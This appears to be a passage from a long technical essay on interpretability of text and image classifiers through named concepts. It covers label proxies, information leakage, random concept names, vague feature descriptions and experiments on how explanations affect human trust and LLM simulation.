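A real proxy score contains errors. The table shows the results if the score's correlation with the output is 0.9 and the analyst minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights.

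| Penalty strength λ | Food | Service | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Without a penalty, the regression gives the proxy no weight because the exact scores for food and service already fully explain the output. As the analyst raises the penalty to get a shorter explanation, weight shifts to the proxy. This can happen even with an imprecise proxy, because under a strong penalty the lasso first selects the concept most correlated with the output. Food and service each have a correlation of 0.71 with the output, so any proxy with a higher correlation enters before them.

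Programs that search for new concepts have the same tendency if they keep any concept that improves the formula. This may be how "Overall Restaurant Quality" got into the lists of Ludan and colleagues.

### Restatements, mediators and components

A concept can strongly predict the label without being a proxy for it. For example, "praises the food" is one component of a review's sentiment. A reader can recognise it without knowing the overall verdict, and an editor can remove it without changing the rest of the review.

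"Good value for money" is a mediator, a concept that lies between other concepts and the output. Better food makes a meal better value, and better value makes the review more positive. But a reader can judge the value separately from the verdict, since a reviewer may find a place cheap for what it offers and still never want to return.

Including a mediator changes what the other weights measure, as with education and work experience in the CV example. When value is on the list, the weight on food measures the effect of better food at equal value. When value is left out, the weight also includes the effect of food through value, and either weight can be useful.

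If the list instead contains food and an exact restatement of the output, the weight on food is 0. That weight comes from comparing reviews that praise the food to different degrees but express the same overall satisfaction, so something else in the reviews must offset the difference in food. Hardly anyone who asks whether food matters has this comparison in mind.

### Testing a suspicious concept

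A quick test is to predict the label from the suspicious concept alone. If that works as well as using the whole list, the other concepts may add little to the prediction. But high accuracy doesn't prove that the concept restates the label. In the made-up dataset of 200 restaurant reviews, praise for the food alone predicts the right label for 78% of reviews, even though it is a genuine component. A restatement can also predict the label poorly if the scorer often gets it wrong.

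Refitting the formula without the concept is more informative. In the example with an exact proxy, removing the proxy leaves the fit unchanged and raises the weights on food and service from 0 to 1, which shows that the list can describe the predictor in more detail. If the fit gets much worse, either the concept contributed something of its own or it was a proxy for components that the list lacks.

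Neither calculation depends on what the concept means, so a person also has to check whether the concept can be judged without judging the label. One way is to try writing texts in which the concept and the label disagree. A negative review that praises the food is easy to write, but one whose author is satisfied overall is nearly a contradiction. In a list of concepts for detecting machine-written text, "sounds like a chatbot wrote it" fails the same test, though it might look like an observation about style. "Uses the word 'delve'" passes, because people use the word too.

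Some proxies become genuine components after a small change in wording. For example, "contains a sentence that states an overall verdict" is a property of the text that an editor can change, as the edit from "hated" to "loved" in the Shorebreak review did. A classifier might respond strongly to such sentences, and editing them would test whether the weight on this concept is right.

### Could the proxy be the right explanation?

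A defender of label proxies could reply that the classifier may compute overall sentiment by combining everything in a review into one internal quantity, and then base its output on that quantity. "Satisfied overall" would then be a good name for it, and a list of separate effects for food and service would leave out the step that combines them.

Even when a concept restates the intended label, the explanation rules out a classifier that mainly responds to the length of the review or the type of restaurant. The explanation can be more useful still when the concept restates a different label. If "the writer is angry" almost completely explains a toxicity classifier, its users should worry about how it treats angry complaints that insult nobody.

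But a large weight on the proxy is weak evidence for such an internal quantity. Any classifier that is right 95% of the time agrees with a perfect restatement of the label on 95% of texts, whatever it computes. The evidence has to come from texts that distinguish the possibilities, such as a review that lists six complaints and ends by saying the evening was wonderful. Even if those texts support the proxy, a reader who wants to know which parts of a review raise its predicted sentiment still needs the components.

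### Filters that ban class names

Some systems try to keep the label out by banning class names from the concept list, as in these two examples from image classification. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose concepts for each class, such as "whiskers" for cats. A filter then removes generic words, near-duplicates and any concept that overlaps with the class name. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead tell GPT-4.1 not to use class names when it names a network's features, and ask again if it does.

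These filters catch the simplest cases, such as a concept called "cat" for the class "cat". They are also necessary for tests in which people or programs try to guess a classifier's output from its explanation, because a class name would reveal the answer. But a filter that compares words will miss a paraphrase, such as "satisfied overall" or "would give four or five stars" for the class "positive".

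De Santis and colleagues print explanations from several image systems, and these include similar cases. For a photograph of a bridegroom, one system used "a wedding", "waiting at the altar" and "groom". For a photograph of a melanoma, another system's most important concept was "cancer". The name doesn't overlap with "melanoma", but judging whether the concept applies seems to require making most of the diagnosis. De Santis and colleagues' own system explained the same melanoma with irregular dark blotches and a blue-white veil, which a doctor can look for before reaching a diagnosis.

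Word filters can also remove too much. For the "business" topic in a news dataset, a strict filter would delete "mentions a small business owner" and keep "is about companies and markets", although the second is much closer to a definition of the topic. Comparing meanings with an embedding model (which turns phrases into lists of numbers) would catch more paraphrases, but it would need a cutoff, and many good components are also close in meaning to the label. Asking whether the concept and the label can disagree is slower, but it directly tests whether the concept restates the label.

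### Label information in the scores

A concept with a harmless name can still carry the label in its scores. Researchers call this leakage and define it with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the score that the formula receives, and Y the label. As Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) explains in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a score leaks information about the label if

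$$I(\hat C; Y) > I(C; Y)$$

In the made-up restaurant data, half of the 200 reviews are positive, so the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. The label is positive for 62% of the noisy reviews and 38% of the quiet ones. Knowing the true answer about noise therefore gives only 0.04 bits of information about the label.

Now suppose a detector returns these scores for "complains about noise":

| | Positive review | Negative review |
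|---|---|---|
| Complains about noise | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Does not complain about noise | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the detector classifies noise correctly in every review. But its exact scores also reveal every label, so they carry the full 1 bit. A linear formula can extract the label if the concept list also contains a clean yes/no version of the concept, such as "mentions a loud room". Ten times the detector's score, minus seven times the yes/no score, minus 1, equals 1 for every positive review and 0 for every negative one. The explanation would then show two large weights on noise, although the formula uses the noise scores only to recover the label.

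Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) turn the definition into a score in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. They subtract I(C;Y) from I(Ĉ;Y), divide by the uncertainty in the label, and replace negative results with zero. The detector above gets 0.96 out of 1. An accurately scored label proxy gets 0, because the concept already contains the information about the label, so a leakage score can't replace the tests for proxies. The score can also miss leakage in a poor detector that loses as much information about the concept as it gains about the label.

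Concept accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models with a linear final formula on artificial tabular data. One used probabilities as concept scores, and the other used unrestricted numbers, which can carry more extra information. Both predicted about 99% of concepts and labels correctly. The team then replaced the predicted concept scores with the true ones, which should not reduce label accuracy if the formula uses the concepts as named. The model with probabilities was as accurate as a formula trained on the true scores, but the model with unrestricted numbers was 30 percentage points less accurate.

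Yes/no scores allow much less leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat a model as free of leakage if its concept detectors are trained without the task label and their outputs are converted to 0 or 1 before entering the formula. In their experiments, leakage scores for such models were close to zero.

But a yes/no answer doesn't guarantee this when a language model does the scoring, because the general tone of a review may influence its answers. In the made-up dataset, 22 of the 100 positive reviews don't praise the food. If the model wrongly answers "yes" for half of them and makes no other mistakes, it is still right about food in 94.5% of all reviews, but the information its answers contain about the label rises from 0.24 to 0.36 bits. With dozens of concepts, many small errors of this kind could add up.

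An analyst can look for leakage by trying to predict the label from concepts that should hardly matter. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) sort concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. They train one classifier on the true values of the least related concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts, then repeat this with more and more concepts. If the scores predict the label better than the true values do, they contain extra information about the label. For restaurant reviews, one could start with parking and opening hours. The test requires the true value of every concept, which is expensive to collect, but a few hundred texts might be enough to detect severe leakage.

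Using this and other measures on image models, Debole and colleagues found that some models predicted the label well from low-quality concepts.

### "Bird pizza" and other meaningless concepts

The clearest evidence that accuracy is a poor test of concept names comes from image experiments with meaningless names. De Santis and colleagues took a system for recognising 200 bird species and replaced each concept with "bird" followed by a random word, as in "bird pizza". The prefix made the object detector more likely to find the "concept" in at least some photographs. The system still came close to the original network's accuracy of 76.7%, and it typically needed only one or two concepts per prediction.

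This worked because the system assigned each concept to particular species and looked for it only in training photographs of those species. If "bird pizza" belongs to the cormorant, the detector may mark it as present in some cormorant photographs, but never in a photograph of a sparrow. A network that learns to predict "bird pizza" from these labels is therefore learning to recognise cormorants. The concept is a label proxy with a meaningless name, so no class-name filter would remove it.

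When De Santis and colleagues looked for every concept in every photograph, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concept names. The real names now did slightly better, as long as each prediction used few concepts. In their own system, real names had a clear advantage with three to five concepts per prediction, but with ten or more, random words did about as well. They acknowledge that limiting the number of concepts doesn't remove leakage completely.

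Concept systems for text can also use class-by-class concepts and label-corrected scores, as Sun and colleagues do. High accuracy from such scores is weak evidence that the concept names describe them. Rerunning the whole procedure with random words in place of the names would show how much the accuracy depends on the names.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that image models could exceed 85% accuracy on 100 classes with random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts. They trace this to models that use only linear steps. If the network's internal activity for an image is a, one matrix turns it into concept scores and another turns the scores into predictions:

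$$W_f\,(W_c\, a) = (W_f W_c)\, a = W a$$

The two steps are equivalent to one linear classifier on the original activity. Tapli and colleagues conclude that such a model's behaviour doesn't depend on the concept list. This is exactly true only if the list is long and varied enough for W_c to preserve all the information in a. With a short list, W_c loses some of that information, so the model's behaviour still depends on which concepts are chosen.

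Their remedy is a non-linear step in the part of the model that computes the concept scores. This prevents the two matrices from merging into one, but it doesn't ensure that each score measures the concept it is named after. Parisini and colleagues used non-linear concept detectors in their experiments, and the scores still leaked.

### Random projections

The formula can also use unnamed, random combinations of a network's internal activity. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this with image networks in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They defined each "concept" as a randomly weighted sum of the network's activity, kept these sums fixed, and trained a final classifier on them. With more random concepts, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a concept layer. Learned concepts from common sources, including lists written by GPT-3, did only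 marginally better than the same number of random ones.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a network's activity consists of two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and its output is 7a₁. Two arbitrary sums serve as concept scores:

$$c_1 = a_1 + 2a_2, \qquad c_2 = 3a_1 - a_2$$

Then c₁ + 2c₂ = 7a₁, so weights of 1 and 2 reproduce the network exactly. If someone had called the first score "praises the food" and the second "complains about noise", then according to the explanation, complaints about noise would count twice as much as praise for the food, and in the same direction. The perfect fit would not be evidence for either claim.

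This also works with larger networks. The scores can be written as c = Pa, where P contains the random weights. If there are at least as many scores as independent ways in which the activity varies, the formula can recover the activity a from c and then apply the network's own final step. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that a network with thousands of neurons may need fewer scores than its size suggests, because its activity often varies in far fewer independent ways. They prove that recovery is exact when the activity lies in a flat, lower-dimensional space.

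This resembles the exact translations between concept lists, such as the one from {food, service} to {food + service, food − service}. But in those translations each name correctly described its score, so a reader could work out how an edit would change the scores and then the output. With the random list, a reader would expect adding a complaint about noise to raise c₂ by one unit, but the edit might change c₁ and c₂ by any amount. The formula is still correct for the actual scores, but readers can't rely on the names to predict how an edit will change the output.

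### Wrong scores behind a trained formula

Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested learned concepts on artificial images of simple objects whose shape, colour and texture they knew. These properties determine which of 36 classes an object belongs to. For each set of concept scores, they compared a trained final classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

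| Source of the concept labels used in training | Concepts correct | Class correct, trained classifier | Class correct, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

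CLIP and DINOv3 supplied labels by comparing images with concept names, and Grounding DINO by detecting the concepts in the images. The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case because it could learn what the scores meant in practice. The fixed rule relied on the literal meaning of the names, and with Grounding DINO it was barely better than guessing (about 3%). Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present. A system that marks most concepts absent can still get many individual concepts right, because most concepts are absent from any one image.

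The third row is encouraging for anyone who trains concept detectors on labels from a language model. The learned concepts were more accurate than their labels because random mistakes largely averaged out in training. Systematic mistakes don't average out, so if a language model consistently labels cheerful reviews as praising the food, even when they don't, a detector trained on those labels will also learn to detect cheerfulness.

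Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that wrong scores and leakage can each occur without the other. The comparison with a fixed rule is hard to repeat for sentiment, because nobody knows the correct rule for turning food, service and noise into a rating. A practical alternative is to replace the scores with human labels for a sample of texts, without refitting the formula. If accuracy falls well below that of a formula trained on human labels, the original formula was using something other than the named concepts.

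### Accuracy when concepts are missing

Leakage also makes it harder to notice that a concept list is incomplete. An analyst can detect a missing confounder from a poor fit, but a model that learns its own concept scores can encode the missing information in them and still fit well.

Parisini and colleagues tested this by removing concepts from five datasets, one of artificial tabular data and four of images. They first measured how well a classifier could predict the label from the true concept values.

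| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy with all concepts | Accuracy with the rest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (artificial numbers) | 2 of 3 | 100% | 79% |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 3 of 5 | 100% | 75% |
| 3dshapes (objects in a room) | 4 of 6 | 100% | 66% |
| CUB (birds) | 22 of 112 | 100% | 84% |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84% |

The reduced lists lacked information that the task needed. But when models learned soft concept scores and the label together, with little training weight on getting the concepts right, accuracy stayed nearly constant because the models had stored the missing information in the remaining scores. With more weight on the concepts, accuracy fell, as expected with an incomplete list. Leakage was higher with the incomplete list in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and training weight.

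These results concern models that learn their concept scores and formula from the same labels. A post-hoc explanation that uses a language model's yes/no answers has fewer ways to compensate for a missing concept, so the omission is more likely to show up as a poor fit. If an analyst replaces those answers with soft scores and the fit improves, that doesn't mean the concept list has become more complete.

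### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been too quick to condemn leakage. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only the true values of the listed concepts will often be inaccurate, and people won't use it. Some information from outside the list has to reach the prediction. On this view, leakage is "benign" if it supplies the missing information while each concept's own information stays in a known place where a user can correct it.

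To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for wrong predictions when the concept scores have their true values. The main test used bird photographs and only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had 22 named scores and 500 unnamed ones. The comparison model had only the 22 named scores, and it learned its concepts and its formula separately.

| | With 500 unnamed scores | Named scores only |
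|---|---|---|
| Species correct | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Quality of concept predictions (ROC-AUC, where 50% is chance) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights. Two named-only models with different random starting points shared 4.45, so the leaky model's overlap was about as high as could be expected. Without the added penalty, the overlap fell to 2.01. The leaky model also became more accurate when a user corrected its concept scores.

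These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins a concept model. They conflict less with the findings of Parisini and colleagues than the titles of the two papers suggest. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the list is incomplete, and that leakage can make a model less reliable on new kinds of data. The location of the extra information also matters. In this example, most of it can be in 500 unnamed scores. Readers who see "other, unnamed" in an explanation know that something is missing, which they wouldn't know if the label were in a score named "noise".

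Comparing only the top five weights can understate the influence of the extra information, because five hundred small weights can have a large combined effect. The extra information raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, so it must determine many predictions, yet it barely appears among the five largest weights. De Santis and colleagues print the summed contribution of all remaining concepts at the end of each explanation, which would make this combined effect easier to see.

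Correcting a score inside a model also differs from changing the input. When a user changes the score for service from 0 to 1, the 500 unnamed scores can stay as they were. If an editor deletes the complaint about the waiter from a review, the unnamed scores may change too, and the explanation doesn't show how. A model can therefore respond sensibly to corrected scores even though its named weights poorly predict what an edit would do.

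Espinosa Zarlenga objects that people who complain about the interpretability of leaky models often don't define interpretability, so their complaints can't be tested. The test with edited texts answers this objection for explanations of a fixed classifier.

The argument for allowing leakage is also weaker for post-hoc explanations. Someone building a new predictor has to choose between accuracy and a strict concept list, but a post-hoc explanation doesn't change the classifier, so a poor fit doesn't reduce its accuracy. If food, service, ambiance and noise account for only 60% of the variation in a classifier's output, that is useful to know, and leaky scores that raise the figure to 95% would hide it.

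### What accuracy says about the names

Accuracy can't show whether the names correctly describe what the scores measure. One can swap the names "food" and "noise" in a fitted formula without changing any prediction, as with features that researchers name after training.

Concept names can affect accuracy when they determine the scores, as when a language model answers a question about each text. A useful test is to repeat the same procedure with random words as the names. If the real concepts predict much better than the random words, their wording contributes to the accuracy. Some may still be label proxies, which would pass this test better than any other concept. If the random words do just as well, the accuracy comes from something else, perhaps labels used in the scoring or a large number of soft scores.

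This comparison probably matters most for methods that calculate how similar a text is to each concept name. These methods give different texts different scores even if the name is nonsense, and a few hundred of those scores may preserve much of the information that the underlying language model encodes about the text. A language model limited to yes-or-no answers would probably answer "no" to most nonsense questions, which gives the formula little information.

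Once people have checked the scores, low accuracy means that the formula is too simple or that the list lacks information needed for the task. High accuracy then means that the listed concepts contain enough information to predict the label in texts like those tested. It does not show that a classifier trained on the same texts uses those concepts.

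## How wording and level of detail steer the reader

Readers of a list of concept names and weights usually can't see the scores behind them, so they learn mostly from the names. Several names may fit a concept about equally well and still lead readers to different conclusions. This effect is easiest to see when only the wording changes and every score and weight stays the same.

### One feature, three names

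Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to hide abusive comments on its website. An analyst finds a feature in the classifier's internal activity with a weight of +1.5 towards "hide". If everything else in a comment adds up to −1, the feature raises the probability of hiding it from 27% to 62%. The analyst has to name the feature, which is active on comments such as "My mother waited NINE HOURS on a trolley. You should be ASHAMED." Nearly all of these comments are angry, report that the hospital treated someone badly, and include words in capitals. The table shows what a reader might infer from each of three possible names.

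| Name | Cause | Blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry tone | The writer's temper | The writer | Ask visitors to be civil |
| Reports mistreatment | What happened at the hospital | The hospital, for hiding complaints | Retrain the classifier to leave complaints visible |
| Uses capital letters | A typing habit | The developers, for letting the classifier use a superficial cue | Convert comments to lower case first |

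The names differ on which edits to the comment should switch the feature off, so the analyst can test them. One edit puts the comment in lower case, another makes it calm but keeps some capitals, and a third removes the nine-hour wait but keeps the anger. If only the lower-case version switches the feature off, "uses capital letters" is the right name, and asking visitors to be civil would be the wrong remedy.

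Edits can't settle every choice of words. "Hostile tone" and "indignant tone" could apply to exactly the same comments, but "hostile" makes the writer sound at fault, while "indignant" suggests the writer has reason to be angry. The classifier's behaviour can't show whether the anger is justified. A plainer name, such as "criticises the staff in strong language", avoids taking a side.

If a language model scores a concept from its name, renaming the concept may also change its scores and weights, unlike renaming this learned feature.

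### Vague names and formal languages

Even a well-chosen name can leave it unclear what the name covers. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, argue that this is a general drawback of explaining models in ordinary language. They studied descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. One description was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", where the related items could be all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza.

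Vagueness and dependence on context are useful in conversation because they let people talk about a complicated world in few words and clarify their meaning when necessary. But someone reading an automatically generated description cannot ask for clarification. Researchers could define a more precise subset of English, but readers would then need training to understand it. Huang and colleagues conclude that it may be better to use a language that already has exact rules, such as a programming language.

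They also tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored highest in GPT-4's own assessment. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the test sentences that fitted its description, and the description covered 50% of the sentences the neuron responded to. Because the team had removed ambiguous sentences from the test, these errors show that many descriptions were wrong even where their meaning was clear. They don't measure the harm done by vagueness.

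The argument about vagueness also applies to concept lists. A review that calls a restaurant "lively" may or may not be complaining about noise. A program can check whether a comment contains three words in capitals, but nobody has an exact rule for whether it reports mistreatment. The program could ask a language model, but the question would still have to include the vague phrase. Insisting on a formal language would therefore favour concepts about the surface of a text, even if the classifier responds to the text's meaning.

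Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, propose a compromise. Their descriptions are patterns built from exact strings, all the forms of a word, and categories such as "color", and can be limited to a context such as politics. These patterns were about as accurate as descriptions in ordinary English, and more consistent. When the team described the same feature several times from different samples of text, the patterns were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that used ordinary English. But most repeated descriptions still differed, so a reader could easily mistake one feature for two.

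The categories are still English words and can mislead. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. Its description was the category "musician", which wrongly implies that the word "guitarist" would activate it strongly.

### Explaining hate speech through adjectives

The kind of word on a list also limits what an explanation can express. In 2025, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues built a system that recognises hate speech and counter-speech (replies that oppose hate speech) and explains posts entirely through adjectives. They took definitions and adjectives from earlier research and, with the help of social scientists, extended them into a list of about 240 German adjectives with English translations, including "abusive", "sarcastic" and "conciliatory". They chose adjectives because these can describe emotion, tone and intent,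 and because people can easily check whether an adjective suits a post.

The program prompts a Llama language model to answer whether each adjective describes the post. The concept score is the probability that the answer begins with "yes", and a small neural network predicts the label from these scores. The main performance measure was macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally. The system averaged 0.69 over five datasets, compared with 0.71 for the best fine-tuned language model in the study, and scored highest of all on two datasets.

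The table shows three explanations from a dataset of Reddit comments. The full explanations list ten adjectives each.

| Comment | Predicted class | Some of the top adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| The writer didn't know enough about the band Queen to notice a film's inaccuracies, and enjoyed it | Counter-speech | differentiating, conciliatory, amused, exclusionary |
| A one-line insult in reply to a crude sexual taunt | Hate speech | hurtful, gender discriminatory, hostile, sexist |
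| The writer tells someone that they have never been on a certain train line in Chicago | Neutral | worried, refuting, condescending, exclusionary |

"Exclusionary" is an odd description of someone enjoying a film, and it also appears for the neutral comment. The explanation ranks the adjective scores after a learned filter scales them and before the network combines them. These values are never negative, so they can't show whether "exclusionary" made counter-speech more or less likely. A reader would probably still take each adjective as a reason for the predicted class.

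The explanation of the insult also attributes sexism to the wrong person. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues point out that "sexist" and "gender discriminatory" describe the earlier taunt, not the reply that the system was classifying. A moderator who relied on it might accuse whoever wrote the reply of sexism. A list of targets could separate "attacks women" from "insults the previous commenter", although a language model could still confuse the two comments when scoring them.

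Who a statement targets matters especially for counter-speech. "Immigrants are liars" and "You are lying about immigrants" might both score high on "hostile" and "condemning", but the first attacks a group and the second attacks someone for what they said about that group. If a classifier treats them differently, these adjectives may not explain why.

A list of claims could record that a post says immigrants commit more crime, which a fact-checker could look up. Calling the post "prejudiced" judges it without identifying the claim. A list of speech acts, meaning what a writer does by writing something, could distinguish using a slur from quoting it to object. Some of the adjectives, such as "anti-Semitic", "threatening" and "refuting", contain part of this information. But each one describes the post as a whole, so "threatening" doesn't show who is threatening whom, and "refuting" doesn't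 show which claim the writer rejects.

Fifteen colleagues of the team rated whether the top five adjectives were relevant to examples of counter-speech. They rated 62% of the adjectives relevant for replies that gave facts and 51% for replies that denounced the hate speech, but only 30% for humorous replies and 25% for questions. This pattern is consistent with adjectives describing tone better than what a reply does. But the list includes "humorous" and "inquiring", so a lack of suitable words can't fully explain the low ratings. The ratings also don't show whether the classifier relied on the adjectives.

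Many of the adjectives are judgments that nearly restate the label. For example, "hateful" is among the most relevant adjectives for hate speech in one version of the system. On a dataset of German posts labelled offensive or not, randomly shuffling the scores for "insulting" lowered macro-F1 by 0.037, compared with a change of less than 0.001 for the average adjective.

The wording of the question strongly affected the scores. When the team added a definition of each adjective, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.63 on the German posts, but macro-F1 barely changed, from 0.781 to 0.778. The adjectives that a reader sees for a post could therefore change noticeably without the accuracy revealing it. On a set of YouTube comments, the correlation was 0.59 and macro-F1 fell from 0.739 to 0.702. Telling the language model to answer as a linguist, a content moderator or some other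 expert changed the scores much less, with correlations averaging about 0.9.

The team also had GPT-4o write a new list of 321 adjectives. It contained only 23.8% of the experts' adjectives, even when synonyms counted as matches. Macro-F1 with GPT-4o's list was 0.778 on the German posts and 0.720 on the YouTube comments, compared with 0.781 and 0.739 with the experts' list. This is one of the clearer cases of two quite different text vocabularies predicting almost equally well. The team compared the lists and their accuracy, but did not test how well each would explain the effect of editing a post.

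### What experiments with people have measured

Boggust and colleagues tested the effect of wording while keeping almost everything else the same. They gave 24 AI experts descriptions of features in GPT-2, some in ordinary English and some in the structured language. For each description, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. The team then checked which phrases actually activated the feature. The structured descriptions did at least as well as the English ones for 9 of the 12 features.

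Extra detail sometimes misled people. One feature responded to variants of the phrase "expected to", but its English description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction, so one participant thought a sentence merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the feature. It activated the feature strongly. Too little detail also caused mistakes. Another feature responded to days of the week within full sentences. The structured description gave only the category, which led many participants to write single words such as "Monday" that activated the feature only slightly. The longer English description led to better phrases.

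This experiment measured whether people could predict a feature's behaviour, not whether they trusted the model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied trust using tabular data on bail decisions. They built a model that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime, then wrote three sets of simple rules that imitated it. Each of 41 law students saw either the real model or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

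| What the student saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The real model, which uses race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules without race, gender or the two criminal-history features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with criminal history but without race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Here, criminal history means earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, the two features the students had most wanted a model to use. The rules could leave out race and gender and still imitate the model because other features were correlated with them. The students trusted the model far more when they didn't see race and gender, even though the instructions warned them that the explanations showed only correlations. With about ten students per group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily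 be chance, but the difference between 10% and 70% is much less likely to be.

The experiment is strong evidence that the choice of listed features can change trust without much change in accuracy. It is weaker evidence about names, because the rules changed too. Replacing "race" with "neighbourhood background" while keeping the rules the same would test the effect of a name. More students would probably trust the model after that change, but the experiment didn't measure this.

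Other studies varied the amount of detail. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explain biased models. Explicitly showing the model's output and the size and direction of each feature's effect improved people's comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations. It also made them perceive slightly more bias (0.22) and, appropriately for a biased model, trust it slightly less (−0.26).

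By contrast, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to explanatory charts raised both people's trust and their sense of how well they understood. The two results don't conflict, because feeling that one understands is different from being able to answer questions correctly, and a fluent paragraph might produce only the feeling. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) found that people's confidence in a medical model's wrong predictions tended to rise as the model gave more explanation.

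The form of a sentence may also matter. *Features of Explainability* (2022) compared causal explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe what would have changed the outcome. Trust scores averaged 26.2 for counterfactual explanations and 20.2 for causal ones, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations. A control group that received neither kind scored 23.1, which was not significantly different from either score, so the study does not show that either form raises or lowers trust relative to the control group.

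None of these experiments tested the inferences about blame and remedy in the hospital example. Researchers could show people the same comments, scores and weights, give each group a different name for the feature, and ask whom they blame and what they would change. Asking them to predict the effect of an edit would also show whether a name that raises trust misleads them.

### When a language model is the reader

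Because such experiments are slow and expensive, some researchers replace the human reader with a language model. They give the model an explanation of a classifier and have it predict the classifier's output on new texts. If the explanation improves the predictions, they count it as useful. They call this property simulatability.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined whether the language model uses the explanation. They used six text datasets, covering news topics, occupations, film reviews and emotions, with seven kinds of concepts. Five came from mathematical methods, including a sparse autoencoder, that break a network's internal activity into parts. The sixth treated single neurons as concepts, and the seventh was a control in which every concept was the name of a class, such as "surgeon". The standard prompts gave the language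 model the real class names, while the anonymised prompts replaced them with labels such as "Class_1".

Each run used 40 texts, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. The language model had to predict the classifier's output on 20 of them, and some prompts also included the other 20 as examples. If it ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label, it would score about 50%.

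With the standard prompts, concept explanations generally raised the scores of three of the four language models by only one to three percentage points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations. Predictions from different prompts agreed 77% to 90% of the time, even when one prompt contained no examples or explanation. On one set of film reviews, all four models gave the correct sentiment for over 90% of reviews but agreed with the classifier on only about half. They were judging the sentiment of the reviews rather than predicting the classifier's mistakes.

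The content of the concepts often made little difference to the scores. To explain the class "dentist", one method showed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class, while another showed "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. Both methods averaged 71.2% on the dataset with dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explicitly telling the language model to reproduce the classifier's output, even where its own answer differed, generally lowered the scores.

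Poché and colleagues don't conclude that the language models ignored the explanations. Some of the small improvements were statistically significant, and the clearest were for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The models also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger models might make better use of an explanation, but they would also label the texts better without it.

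Anonymising the classes prevents the language model from relying only on what it learned in training about dentists or film reviews, but it favours concepts that stand in for the class labels. With the anonymised prompts, the control that used class names as concepts outperformed every other kind of concept, scoring 2.2 percentage points higher than the sparse autoencoder and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. If the explanation connects "Class_1" with the concept "surgeon", the language model can infer what the hidden label means and classify the texts itself. With the standard prompts, the same control was only 0.2 points better than no explanation.

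The same problem can affect any evaluation in which a language model judges named concepts. For example, a model told that "praises the food" has a weight of +2.0 may correctly predict a positive label for a review that praises the food, but it would probably have made the same prediction without the weight. A simple control is to shuffle the names among the weights and repeat the test. If the score barely changes, the original score is not evidence that the names are right. Poché and colleagues recommend using more texts that the classifier gets wrong, unfamiliar or difficult tasks, several language models, and a control that deliberately reveals the labels.

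Edited texts are especially useful where a classifier departs from common sense. BERT, for example, reacts more strongly than people do to a change in a restaurant's service. A language model that relies on its own knowledge of reviews would probably predict a reaction close to the human one. A good explanation of BERT should bring that prediction closer to what BERT does.

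## Are explanations relative to a vocabulary?

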